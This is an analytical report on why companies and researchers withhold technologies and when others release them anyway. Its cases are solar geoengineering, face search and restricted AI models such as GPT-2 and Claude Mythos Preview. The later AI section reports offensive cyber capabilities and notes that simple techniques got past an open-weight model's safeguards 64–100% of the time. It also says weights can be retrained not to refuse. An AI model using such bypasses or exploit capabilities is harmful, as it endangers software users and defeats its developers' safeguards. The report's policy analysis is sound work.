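In January 2022 more than 60 scholars launched the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign that hundreds of researchers have since signed. It asks governments to rule out deployment and to stop funding the technology's development. Governments have made no such agreement. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on the subject and adopted neither. Researchers continue to make the legal case for non-use. *Precaution means non-use* (University of Amsterdam, 2026) reports their conclusion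 that international law already weighs against using the technology.

Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have gone further and banned geoengineering. Legislators in 29 American states introduced 70 such bills in the latest session, and one passed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* attributes the bills mostly to the false belief that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals. Evidence that the technology was safe would do little to persuade people who believe that. Florida's law forbids any release meant to affect the temperature or sunlight, so it covers a two-kilogram experiment as well as a fleet of aircraft.

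### Whether anyone has copied the first releases

Hardly anyone has copied Make Sunsets. In September 2022 a British researcher, Andrew Lockley, launched a balloon that released about 400 g of sulphur dioxide. But SRM360's *SATAN*, titled after the acronym of Lockley's project, dates the project's start to 2021, before Iseman's first launch. Stardust followed a year after Make Sunsets, but it uses a different particle, seeks different customers and has released none of its particles in the stratosphere. Make Sunsets has offered its patented method free of royalties, according to Chalmin, who writes for a group that campaigns against geoengineering.

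An earlier case ended the same way. In July 2012 the American businessman Russ George dumped 100 tons of iron dust into the Pacific to feed algae that would absorb carbon dioxide. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the dumping a one-off.

Louise Brown's birth proved that IVF could work, but other actors learned nothing about solar geoengineering's reliability from these releases, because a few kilograms of sulphur dioxide can't cool the planet measurably. They did learn that a release could provoke a ban. Harvard, the richer institution, gave up its own experiment nearly two years after the first balloon went up. This resembles the last row of the ten-actor illustration, in which the first use makes everyone else more reluctant.

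Opposition has also stopped careful groups but not careless ones. Harvard had a reputation to protect and had promised to heed an independent committee, while Make Sunsets had no such committee and seems to benefit from criticism.

### Why no threatened country has acted

No desperate country has tried solar geoengineering, though people have long predicted that one would be the first to deploy it. An old Vice article, for example, asks who could stop the Maldives, whose islands lie barely above the sea, from sending up aircraft full of sulphates.

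Price is one reason the Maldives has not deployed solar geoengineering. A technology that is cheap for the world can still be ruinous for a country whose economy produces about $7 billion a year. The Maldives would also need aircraft, crews and airfields for decades. It depends on tourists and larger states, any of which could object. If a monsoon failed in India after deployment, the Maldives would be blamed whether or not the particles had caused it.

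Many poor countries also don't want the technology. In 2023, African environment ministers called for a global mechanism to prevent its use. Their countries depend heavily on rain-fed farming, and rainfall is the least certain part of the models' projections. The free-driver argument is based on the assumption that the countries suffering most from heat want the most cooling, but some of them may fear solar geoengineering as much as the heat.

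India and China both face severe heat and are large enough to pay for solar geoengineering and resist outside pressure, so weakness is a less likely explanation for their restraint. They may not see an emergency yet. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change has so far had only marginal effects on human societies, and that there is probably no clear threshold at which anyone would declare an emergency.

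### How long blocked tests can keep it unreliable

The claim that restraint ends when a technology becomes cheap and reliable does not yet apply to solar geoengineering, which is close to being cheap but not to being reliable. Its opponents in effect keep it from becoming reliable by blocking experiments. They do so because nobody has shown that the technology is safe, which cannot be shown without experiments.

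This kind of restraint needs no treaty and little sacrifice, but it is weakening. *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) describes an October meeting in Reykjavik that drew more than 250 people from six continents. Chalmin reports that funding almost tripled in 2025. A company that tests particles inside an aircraft gives protesters less to object to, and a government with an air force could run tests without anyone's permission. Small experiments will probably become routine within a few years, at least in Britain.

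Experiments like SCoPEx would not make the technology reliable. SCoPEx could have improved the models' chemistry by measuring how chalk behaves in a plume, but only deployment could show what a million tonnes a year would do to the monsoon. Even then, scientists might need many years to separate its effects from ordinary bad weather. Heninger's explanation therefore slightly overstates the protesters' influence, because the experiments they stopped would not have resolved the largest uncertainties.

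If a government does spray the stratosphere, it may well do so before anyone has proved the method safe. The heart patients of 1968 accepted terrible odds because they were dying, and a country that had just lost many people to a heatwave might accept poor odds too. But the patients risked only their own lives, while spraying would put everyone else at risk too.

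## Face search: held back by large companies, sold by a small one

Face search puts people at risk without their consent, as solar geoengineering would on a larger scale. It lets a user learn a stranger's name, so the stranger can no longer count on going unrecognised in public. Google and Facebook had the technology by the 2010s but did not release it. Small companies then sold it, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, has been considering a version for its smart glasses.

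### How a photograph becomes a name

A program finds the face in a photograph, crops it and passes it to a neural network, which turns it into a list of numbers. Engineers can train the network on sets of three photographs: two of the same person, a and p, and one of somebody else, n. If f(x) is the list for photograph x, they adjust the network until, as often as possible,

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + m < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

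where m is a fixed margin. Photographs of the same person then produce lists that are close together, even if the lighting or the haircut has changed. FaceNet, a system that Google researchers published in 2015, uses 128 numbers for each face.

A face search engine collects photographs from the web, converts each face into a list of numbers, and stores the list with the address of the page it came from. When someone uploads a picture of a stranger, the engine finds the stored lists closest to that face's list and shows their pages, which often give a name.

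False matches increase with the size of the collection. If photographs of two different people match with probability q, a search through N photographs returns about qN false matches. Even if q is one in a billion, a search through 40 billion photographs returns about 40. The right person will usually rank above them, but if that person isn't in the collection, the top match will be somebody who looks similar.

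### What Google and Facebook held back

According to ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms*, Google put off launching face recognition as early as 2010, after critics attacked Buzz, a social network that made public the names of the people its users emailed most. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said the company would plan and review anything involving face recognition very carefully.

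Schmidt went further in May 2011, saying that building a database of faces would cross "the creepy line". Newser's *Google* (2011) reported his prediction that "some company, by the way, is going to cross that line". IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011), a notice from an association of privacy professionals, also records the worry that popularising the technology might lead governments to pass broad laws with unintended consequences. On 31 May Schmidt told a conference, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." He added that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop. Consumer Watchdog's column *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* quotes him sceptically.

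Schmidt found the technology's accuracy "very concerning", an example of what Bostrom calls a fear of success. But the technology was not very accurate by later standards. According to the Star Tribune, Schmidt told an audience in Minnesota that Google's system had a 50% chance of identifying someone from a front-on photograph if at least 13 pictures of that person were online. *Automated facial recognition* (2011) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University identified about a third of the people they tested from a snapshot, using software that Google had recently bought.

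By 2017 Facebook had a prototype that could identify people by their faces. The New York Times journalist Kashmir Hill described one of its engineers, Tommer Leyvand, wearing a hat with a smartphone strapped to the brim that named the people he looked at. Six years later the company still had not released such a product, according to a passage from Hill's article in Schneier (2023), *On Technologies for Automatic Facial Recognition*. IAPP reports that in 2021 Andrew Bosworth, now Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that technology able to identify someone at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and that the company needed to debate widespread access to it with the public.

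Both companies did use face recognition in narrower ways. Google Photos groups pictures by face, and Facebook suggested the names of friends to tag until November 2021, when it shut the system down and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. They held back from identifying strangers, but they published research on face recognition. Facebook published DeepFace in 2014 and Google published FaceNet a year later, and academics at Carnegie Mellon soon released free software based on FaceNet's method.

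### Clearview AI

Hoan Ton-That, an Australian programmer who had made little-known phone apps, and Richard Schwartz, a former aide to a New York mayor, started the company that became Clearview AI. Ton-That hired one engineer to write a program that collected faces from websites and another to build a recognition system from academic papers. Peter Thiel invested $200,000 in 2017. By the time Hill revealed the company's existence in January 2020, it had raised about $7 million.

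By then Clearview claimed to have more than three billion images from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other sites. Hill wrote that such technology had until then been "taboo because of its radical erosion of privacy", in a passage quoted in *Sure, that might lead to a dystopian future or something, but* (2020).

Nearly everything Clearview needed had become cheap. The research was free, and people had uploaded the photographs themselves, often with their names attached. If each face is stored as 128 four-byte numbers, three billion faces take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk, though the photographs need much more space.

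Police adopted Clearview quickly. The Indiana State Police tried it in February 2019 and solved a case within 20 minutes. A detective in Gainesville, Florida, ran photographs from unsolved cases and identified more than 30 suspects. Clearview gave officers free 30-day trials, and those who liked it recommended it to colleagues in other forces. This is one of the clearest examples in this report of adoption spreading by imitation, because each satisfied officer made the next adoption more likely. Clearview said in January 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the past year. A client list leaked to BuzzFeed News the next month had more than 2,200 entries in 27 countries, including private companies, though many had only tried it. Clearview's website later advertised more than 40 billion images, according to Reason (2024).

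The tests of accuracy differ too much for an exact comparison, but the improvement is plain.

| System and date | Test | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, 2011 | Snapshots of volunteers | About a third |
| Google's withheld system | Front-on photograph, at least 13 pictures online | 50% |
| NTechLab, 2015 | One face hidden among a million others | 73% |
| Clearview, 2020 | Police photographs, by the company's own account | Up to 75% |
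| Clearview, 2021 | US government test with 12 million mugshots | Over 99% |

Mugshots are sharp and face the camera, so the last figure is too optimistic for a blurred frame from a shop's security camera.

### FindFace and PimEyes

NTechLab, a Russian start-up whose algorithm beat Google's in the 2015 test, sold face search before Clearview did. In February 2016 it launched FindFace, an app that let anyone photograph a stranger and search for them on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. Within weeks, some users were using it to expose women who had appeared in pornography. NTechLab closed the public app in 2018 and concentrated on governments and businesses.

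Two Polish programmers started PimEyes in 2017. It searches the open web but not social networks. Anyone can subscribe for about $30 a month. In 2022 Hill tested it on a dozen consenting colleagues, and it found photographs of all of them. Its rules allow customers to search only for their own faces, but nothing stopped them from searching for other people's.

FindFace was on sale before Clearview had a product, and PimEyes began while Clearview was still secret, so the dates don't support the common description of them as Clearview's imitators. Their founders were probably responding independently to the same published research and the same supply of photographs. Later services such as FaceCheck.ID show clearer signs of imitation, since their founders could see that people would pay.

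### Wrongful arrests, fines and bans

In November 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid on suspicion of stealing handbags in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. A Louisiana sheriff's office had relied on a match from Clearview. Reid spent nearly a week in jail. By early 2025 journalists had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after false matches from several companies' systems.

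These failures slowed adoption much less than the deaths of 1968 slowed heart transplants. A surgeon lost the patient, but a detective who follows a bad match usually loses some time, and the person arrested suffers most of the harm. Correct matches can also do harm, as when a stalker identifies a woman on a train, and better accuracy increases that danger.

European regulators treated Clearview's whole database as illegal. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no offices in the European Union, argues that the EU's privacy law doesn't apply to it, and has largely ignored the fines. In Britain, a tribunal cancelled a £7.5 million fine in 2023, but a higher tribunal overturned most of that ruling in October 2025. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face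 databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras.

Illinois had more power over Clearview, an American company. A 2008 state law requires companies to get consent before they collect the geometry of someone's face, and lets people sue for $1,000 or more. Clearview argued that it only did for photographs what Google does for links. In 2022 it settled one lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies and individuals in the United States, which left police as its main customers. In 2025 it settled another by giving the people in its database a 23% stake, then worth about $52 million, because it could not afford a large cash payment.

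Meta paid about $2 billion to settle lawsuits in Illinois and Texas over Facebook's photo-tagging system, which only helped users name their friends. A small company could do something much more intrusive and risk far less money.

### Meta's glasses

The large companies did not follow Clearview at first. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition and Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its software. Microsoft said it did not sell face recognition to American police departments and would not until there was a national law. Meta considered adding face recognition to its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but dropped the idea over technical difficulties and ethical concerns, according to *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman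 Observer.

Meta took up the idea again in early 2025. Its plan, called Name Tag, would let wearers identify people and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant. In an internal document that May, staff acknowledged "safety and privacy risks" and proposed offering the feature first at a conference for blind people, but the company did not do so. The staff also thought the timing was good because civil society groups that would normally attack Meta would be busy with other concerns.

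Meta's plan was narrower than Clearview's product because it did not intend to let wearers look up just anyone. The company was considering whether to recognise only a wearer's contacts on its platforms or also strangers with public accounts on a site such as Instagram.

In June 2026 WIRED found working parts of the system in the glasses' companion app, which was on more than 50 million phones. The code could turn faces into biometric signatures and would have stored unrecognised faces on the user's phone, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026). Meta had never switched the system on, and removed nearly all of the code the day after WIRED's report. Before the report, a spokesman had said that "the feature does not exist". Afterwards he called it "purely exploratory". In *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App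 After Public Outcry*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) celebrated the removal as a victory. But Meta's licence to use another company's face recognition software reportedly remained active, according to Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta's privacy safeguards and AI ambitions*.

A month later Bosworth confirmed that Meta was still considering face recognition. He said that blind people most often ask to know who is in the room with them, and that veterans with brain injuries want help remembering whom they are talking to. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* that Bosworth stressed these users want to recognise people they know and are not asking for a central database of faces. The head of the National Federation of the Blind said he would support offering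 the glasses at its conference. The need is real, but it does not explain why Meta would identify strangers from their Instagram accounts.

Meta also has commercial reasons to add face recognition to its glasses. Its partner EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025, and companies such as OpenAI are working on wearable devices. People involved told the New York Times that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted face recognition to set the glasses apart and make their assistant more useful. It would also be central to a "super sensing" model that keeps a record of the wearer's day. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a prototype that records sound continuously and takes a photograph every few seconds. Executives have discussed leaving its warning light off.

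So far Meta has not followed through. *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), a list of what the company announced at its annual event on 23 September, includes a pair of glasses without a camera but does not mention face recognition. That month Norway was considering restrictions on Meta's glasses, according to *Norway Considers Ban On Meta Glasses' New Facial Recognition Features* (Hawkins, 2026). By October, regulators in several countries were moving from warnings to restrictions on wearable cameras, according to *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* (Kimery, 2026).

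### Principle, liability or reputation

Google and Meta could afford face search before Clearview existed, so cost wasn't what held them back. Falling costs mattered because they let companies with less to lose enter the market. This supports the first half of the claim about restraint, that someone will release a withheld technology once it is cheap and works. The second half, that the companies that held back will then follow, has less support. Ten years after FindFace, neither Google nor Meta is known to have released a search engine for strangers' faces.

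Concern for reputation has weakened more than any other restraint. Google hesitated after the criticism of Buzz, while Meta's staff made their plan in 2025 hoping that critics would be distracted. But the American Civil Liberties Union and 75 other organisations called on Meta to abandon the plan, and EPIC (2026), a privacy group, urged regulators to block it.

Legal risk has fallen less. The Trump administration is friendly to large technology companies, and in January 2025 Meta relaxed the internal privacy reviews it had agreed to in a federal settlement. But Texas opened an investigation into the glasses in May 2026, and the Illinois law still applies. If a million bystanders in Illinois each claimed $1,000, the total would be $1 billion.

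Principle is the hardest motive to judge. Schmidt and Bosworth may have meant what they said, and Meta's refusal to build a universal search tool may reflect a real scruple, though a cautious lawyer would also advise it. But Meta put the code on millions of phones before holding the public debate that Bosworth had said was needed, which is evidence against a principled motive.

Smaller companies seem to have influenced Meta only indirectly. Meta said in its February statement that "some products already exist in the market", and in 2024 two Harvard students had connected Meta's glasses to PimEyes and identified strangers on the Boston subway. Meta's restraint therefore no longer fully protected anyone from being identified through its own glasses. But Meta had little to fear from PimEyes as a competitor, whereas an AI company has more to fear when a smaller rival releases a similar model.

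If Meta releases the feature on its glasses everywhere except Illinois and Texas, fear of lawsuits will look like the strongest restraint it had left. Google withheld an app that matched selfies to paintings from users in those two states in 2018, and their face-data laws later cost Meta $2 billion.

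## AI models held back for safety, from GPT-2 to Mythos

An AI company that withholds a model risks losing customers to a rival that releases a similar one. Google and Facebook felt little of this pressure when they withheld face search. Among AI companies, its strength has varied. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to write fake news. Google kept its chatbot LaMDA from the general public until after OpenAI's ChatGPT became hugely popular in late 2022. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations because the model was so good at hacking.

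All of these are language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A trained model consists of a long list of numbers, called its parameters or weights. A company can keep the weights to itself and let customers use the model over the internet, which lets it watch for misuse, block requests and withdraw access. If it publishes the weights, the model becomes an open-weight model. Anyone can then download, run and modify it, and the copies can't be recalled.

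### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published a paper describing it, but released only the smallest of four versions. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) attributes the decision to fears of misuse, such as generating fake news stories. OpenAI then released the larger versions at intervals. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that staged release left time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

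| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of the model's text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Several groups studied GPT-2 for OpenAI. A survey by Cornell University researchers found that people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which it considered too low to rely on alone. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model, partly because the increase in credibility was small.

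By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a model of the largest size. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, published one. They put the cost at about $50,000 in cloud computing. By 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy could train a model of that size for $672.

Most of the groups that could have released a model comparable to GPT-2 in the first six months after OpenAI withheld it didn't, and some held back models of their own. Hugging Face declined to release a large chatbot model, and the Allen Institute for AI, with the University of Washington, withheld the larger versions of its text generator, Grover. The institute's head, Oren Etzioni, applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI's policy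 director, Jack Clark, replied in effect that laboratories needed practice at handling risky research before the stakes rose.

Rival releases do not seem to have led OpenAI to publish GPT-2 sooner. It kept to its schedule after others had published larger models, and it had no product to defend. The lack of misuse also does not settle whether the delay was necessary. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once such models wrote more reliably and coherently, so GPT-2 may not have been good enough for many people to want to misuse it.

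### LaMDA and ChatGPT

Google had a convincing chatbot well before ChatGPT. In January 2020 its researchers described one called Meena, and Google said it would not yet offer even a research demonstration because of safety and bias problems. It presented a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Two engineers behind the work, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for public access. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives refused, at least once on the grounds that the program didn't meet Google's safety and fairness standards. Both men left and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. By then Google was letting small groups try LaMDA in a few narrow demonstrations.

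Google's reasons were partly commercial. Chatbots state falsehoods fluently, and people rely on Google for facts. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company faced much more "reputational risk" than a start-up, according to CNBC. Meta had run into this risk in November, when it withdrew the public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of complaints that it invented facts and references.

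OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had used people's ratings of the model's answers to make it more helpful and less offensive, but it still made things up. A million people signed up within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by the end of January. The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. It opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

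LaMDA had not become reliable in those 16 weeks. Google's first advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and the company's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. Bloomberg later reported that employees testing Bard had asked Google not to launch it. Price hadn't held Google back, since it had built the technology itself. But holding back now threatened its advertising revenue, because people might take their questions to a chatbot and stop seeing the advertisements beside Google's search results. ChatGPT had also shown that the public would tolerate errors, so a failure looked less damaging.

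A small company had gone first, as Clearview AI did with face search, but this time the rich company that had held back followed within four months. Even the Medical Research Council took longer to reverse its policy on IVF, which it did within about a year of the first birth.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded with an emphasis on safety, also changed course. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. When it released Claude in March 2023, it explained that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. In its view, other companies' releases had reduced the harm that its own could do.

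### Claude Mythos Preview

Three years later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model ahead of the public ones, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic says in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic had not designed the model specifically for hacking, and attributes these skills to its strength in coding and reasoning.

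Anthropic gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing. Its launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Participants would pay once the credits ran out.

It is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up by withholding Mythos. Logan Graham, who leads its team for testing dangerous capabilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*). Charging the world's largest technology companies for access is also good business. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger.

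The research group Epoch AI checked that accusation in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw once somebody has pointed it out. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored two to three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that the abilities were not just "hype", but it was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at that.

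### How soon others matched it

Anthropic expected other developers to release comparable models, and in April Graham forecast that they would do so in 6 to 18 months.

| Model and developer | Available | Time since Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI | April 2026 | Less than a month | Completed a simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI, improved version | June 2026 | Under 3 months | Ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks |
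| GLM-5.3, Z.ai | Weights in late August 2026 | Nearly 5 months | 50 successes in 410 attempts, against 56 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI | Weights in November 2026 | About 7 months | Comparable to Mythos 5 on three simulated networks |

The simulated attack in the first row comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. It has 32 steps, and no model had completed it before Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Ten runs are too few to show that a model with three successes is better than one with two. Epoch AI also points out that some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which made GPT-5.5 look closer than it was. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly better than Mythos Preview. By then, however, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) put the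 improved GPT-5.5-Cyber ahead of Mythos 5 on key tests. Graham's shortest forecast was too long for OpenAI, which had nearly finished its comparable model when he made the forecast.

How soon the open-weight models caught up depends on the test. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), says that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The count of 50 successes against 56 in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) supports this. But on Epoch AI's broader index, GLM-5.3 scores about where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison calls for some caution. Z.ai's headline score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test that uses known flaws, doesn't help much, because Epoch AI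 thinks the strongest models have nearly reached that test's ceiling.

The evidence for Kimi K3.1 Pro is better because AISI ran both models in the same conditions. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports similar results on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the networks were not connected to the internet, that AISI had switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5, and that a successful run with Kimi cost about $42. Kimi ran as its developer had released it and refused none of the tasks.

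### The usual lag

Before these comparisons, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated how far open-weight models usually trail closed ones. It tested models on 70 short security problems, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated company network of about 20 machines that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier on the short problems and from almost seven months earlier on the network. The network had no human defenders, so success there does not mean that a model could take over a well-defended company's network.

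| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, releases of January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private tests | 8–10 months |

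The figure for general ability is Epoch AI's average since January 2026. The last two rows, from *How far behind are open models?*, suggest that public tests overstate how well open-weight models perform. One possible reason is that developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2's hacking ability resembled that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before.

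An average lag doesn't predict when others will match one exceptional model. If open-weight models trail the trend for closed models by four to seven months, and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of that trend, they should have taken 11 to 14 months to match it. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available after seven months. The calculation gives seven months only with the lowest values, a lead of three months and a lag of four. A more likely explanation is that the trend sped up. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with the institute's November 2025 estimate of 8 months. It also reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends.

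Progress was also uneven. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of result on 41 difficult tasks, while the leading models did so on about 20. Anyone judging Mythos Preview's lead from that test would have expected it to last much longer than it did.

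### Copying, independent arrival and answering a rival

A later model with the same abilities may be a copy of the withheld one. The Brown graduates, for example, copied GPT-2 using OpenAI's published description. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which researchers call distillation. Withholding the stronger model makes distillation harder. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 had poor results because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer who collected Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill.

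OpenAI didn't copy Mythos Preview, since it was already finishing a comparable model when Anthropic made its announcement. It is less clear whether Z.ai worked independently. In *GLM-5.3*, its description of its model, Z.ai says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it extended the later stages of training. But *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws. Both accounts are compatible with independent work, and so is Anthropic's remark that models gain hacking skill as they get better at coding. If Anthropic is right, withholding one model can do little to stop hacking ability from spreading, because every large developer wants a model that writes good code.

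In Bard's case, Google had the ability before its rival did and copied only the rival's decision to release. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 partly in response to a rival's restraint. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai presented the model as a challenge to the restricted access to Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Anthropic had left many potential users without access, and Z.ai could offer them an alternative. Restraint can thus encourage the release it is meant to delay, even if the technology hasn't become any cheaper.

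But it had become cheaper. AISI estimated that a full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's older models and $46 with GLM-5.2. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model, cost $1.19.

### Withholding spread as well

OpenAI planned to offer its comparable model only to a small set of companies, much as Anthropic had. It used an existing programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, so it was at most partly copying Anthropic's decision. By August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, both companies required organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

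Even Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while selected security partners tested the model, then released them under a licence that lets anyone use them. Moonshot said in October that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities before publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026), although AISI's tests suggest that plenty remained. Restraint therefore spread from one company to the next, but in a weaker form. A two-week delay is long enough to look for faults in the safeguards but far too short for the rest of the world to repair its software.

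Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Open-weight developers have a harder task because anyone with the weights can usually train the model not to refuse.

Anthropic has loosened its own restrictions without dropping them. Since October 2026, qualified security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer blocked requests. This is a smaller reversal than Google's, and Anthropic probably faced less competitive pressure, since it could sell the same model's coding skills while still restricting hacking.

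### Misuse so far

Little misuse has been documented. Hackers had misused AI before Mythos Preview, and Axios noted in April that China had used Anthropic's earlier models to automate a spying campaign against 30 organisations. By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to it. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models.

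A month is a short time, and attribution is difficult because someone who runs a downloaded model on private machines leaves no record with its developer. GLM-5.3 was certainly capable of attacks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which it produced working attacks on six successive releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in computing. No provider's safeguards stopped the researchers, but they had spent more than $100,000 on preparation, and similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed.

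### What the delay bought defenders

Anthropic says that Project Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before malicious hackers had comparable models. Public records also show a surge in the number of serious flaws reported at 21 notable organisations, to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the newest models, including Mythos Preview, had done a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks.

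Epoch AI suspects that much of the surge came from the hundred million dollars of free use, which would have uncovered many flaws even with an older model. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Mythos Preview's main practical advantage may have been fewer false alarms, which saves time for the people who have to check each report.

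Withholding Mythos Preview helped only through the repairs that defenders finished before attackers had a comparable model. If Anthropic had released it to everyone in April, the same companies could have searched for the same flaws, but criminals would have been searching at the same time. For software whose makers belonged to Glasswing, the head start lasted five to seven months, depending on whether one counts to GLM-5.3 or to Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was shorter if attackers could get round the safeguards on GPT-5.5. Software makers outside the programme had no access to Mythos Preview, but within a month they could use GPT-5.5, which did nearly as well in AISI's simulated attack.

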